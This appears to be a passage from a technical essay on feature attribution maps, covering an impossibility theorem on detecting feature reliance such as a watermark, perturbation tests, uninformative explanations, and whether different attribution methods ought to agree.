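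The theorem based on this construction concerns a reviewer who looks at a map and decides whether the model depends on a feature. Specificity is the chance of clearing a model that ignores the feature, and sensitivity is the chance of catching one that uses it, both in the worst case:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 50% for each, so using the map is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. Like the construction, this result requires a rich class of models and a baseline with values outside the neighbourhood that the reviewer cares about. It also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the reviewer has only the map for that one input.

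The theorem proves that complete methods can agree exactly and still not determine how the model behaves near the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites it instead as proof that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, which would be less awkward for a claim of invariance.

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, because a worst-case result doesn't show that maps usually fail. They considered the one-feature models axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. They prove that under mild conditions on the baseline, a complete method's score at x = 1 has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

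Simpler tasks remain possible. The plain gradient can show, with perfect specificity and sensitivity, whether a small enough change in the feature affects the output. The theorem also does not apply to linear models, or when a reviewer finds an IG score of zero at every input in a region containing the paths.

Bilodeau and colleagues also analyse a method that needs no maps, which is to change the feature at random n times and see whether the output moves. This never accuses a model that ignores the feature. For a single feature, its sensitivity is

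1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is how far the feature may move, and L is the maximum rate at which the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five tries give a sensitivity of 92%. For a watermark of ten pixels that can all vary independently, it takes about 20,000 tries to exceed 90% sensitivity. A reviewer who knows what the watermark looks like needs far fewer tries, but learns only about that watermark.

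Maps can also agree because they are all uninformative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model yet give the user no information beyond the prediction. One of its examples is the gradient of a piecewise constant function, which is zero almost everywhere whatever values the function takes. A reviewer should therefore confirm both that the maps leave out the watermark and that they still highlight features known to matter.

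### Is invariance worth having?

Many researchers expect attribution methods to disagree because they measure different things. Elangovan and Ting partly accept this view, and object that training for consensus presumes that consensus is always desirable and achievable. They add that in a hospital, differing maps still have to lead to a usable decision. They prefer to find, before deployment, architectures whose explanations are stable under several methods.

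Requiring attribution methods to agree fully can make a model less accurate. Suppose a credit model's score rises with income up to $50,000 and then levels off, and the applicant earns $80,000. IG from an income of zero gives income a high score, while the plain gradient gives it zero. Both results are correct. A regulator may want to know that income contributed a lot to the decision, and the applicant may want to know that earning more wouldn't help. In an additive model, IG equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline at every income only if the score is a straight line in income on each side of the baseline. The score then couldn't level off at $50,000, even if that gave better predictions.

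A claim that the methods give the same ranking is less restrictive. Satisfying it may be worth the loss of accuracy if many people will explain the same model with different tools, or if a company could otherwise choose the method that makes its model look best.

Disagreement between methods is hardest to justify for a feature that should have no effect. The correct score is then zero, whether it measures the effect of a small change or the feature's total contribution, so a claim that the methods give the same verdict requires little beyond the exclusion itself. If one method still gives the watermark a clearly higher score than it does in the control networks, the reviewer should repeat the direct test with other strengths and positions of the watermark, even if no other map highlights it.
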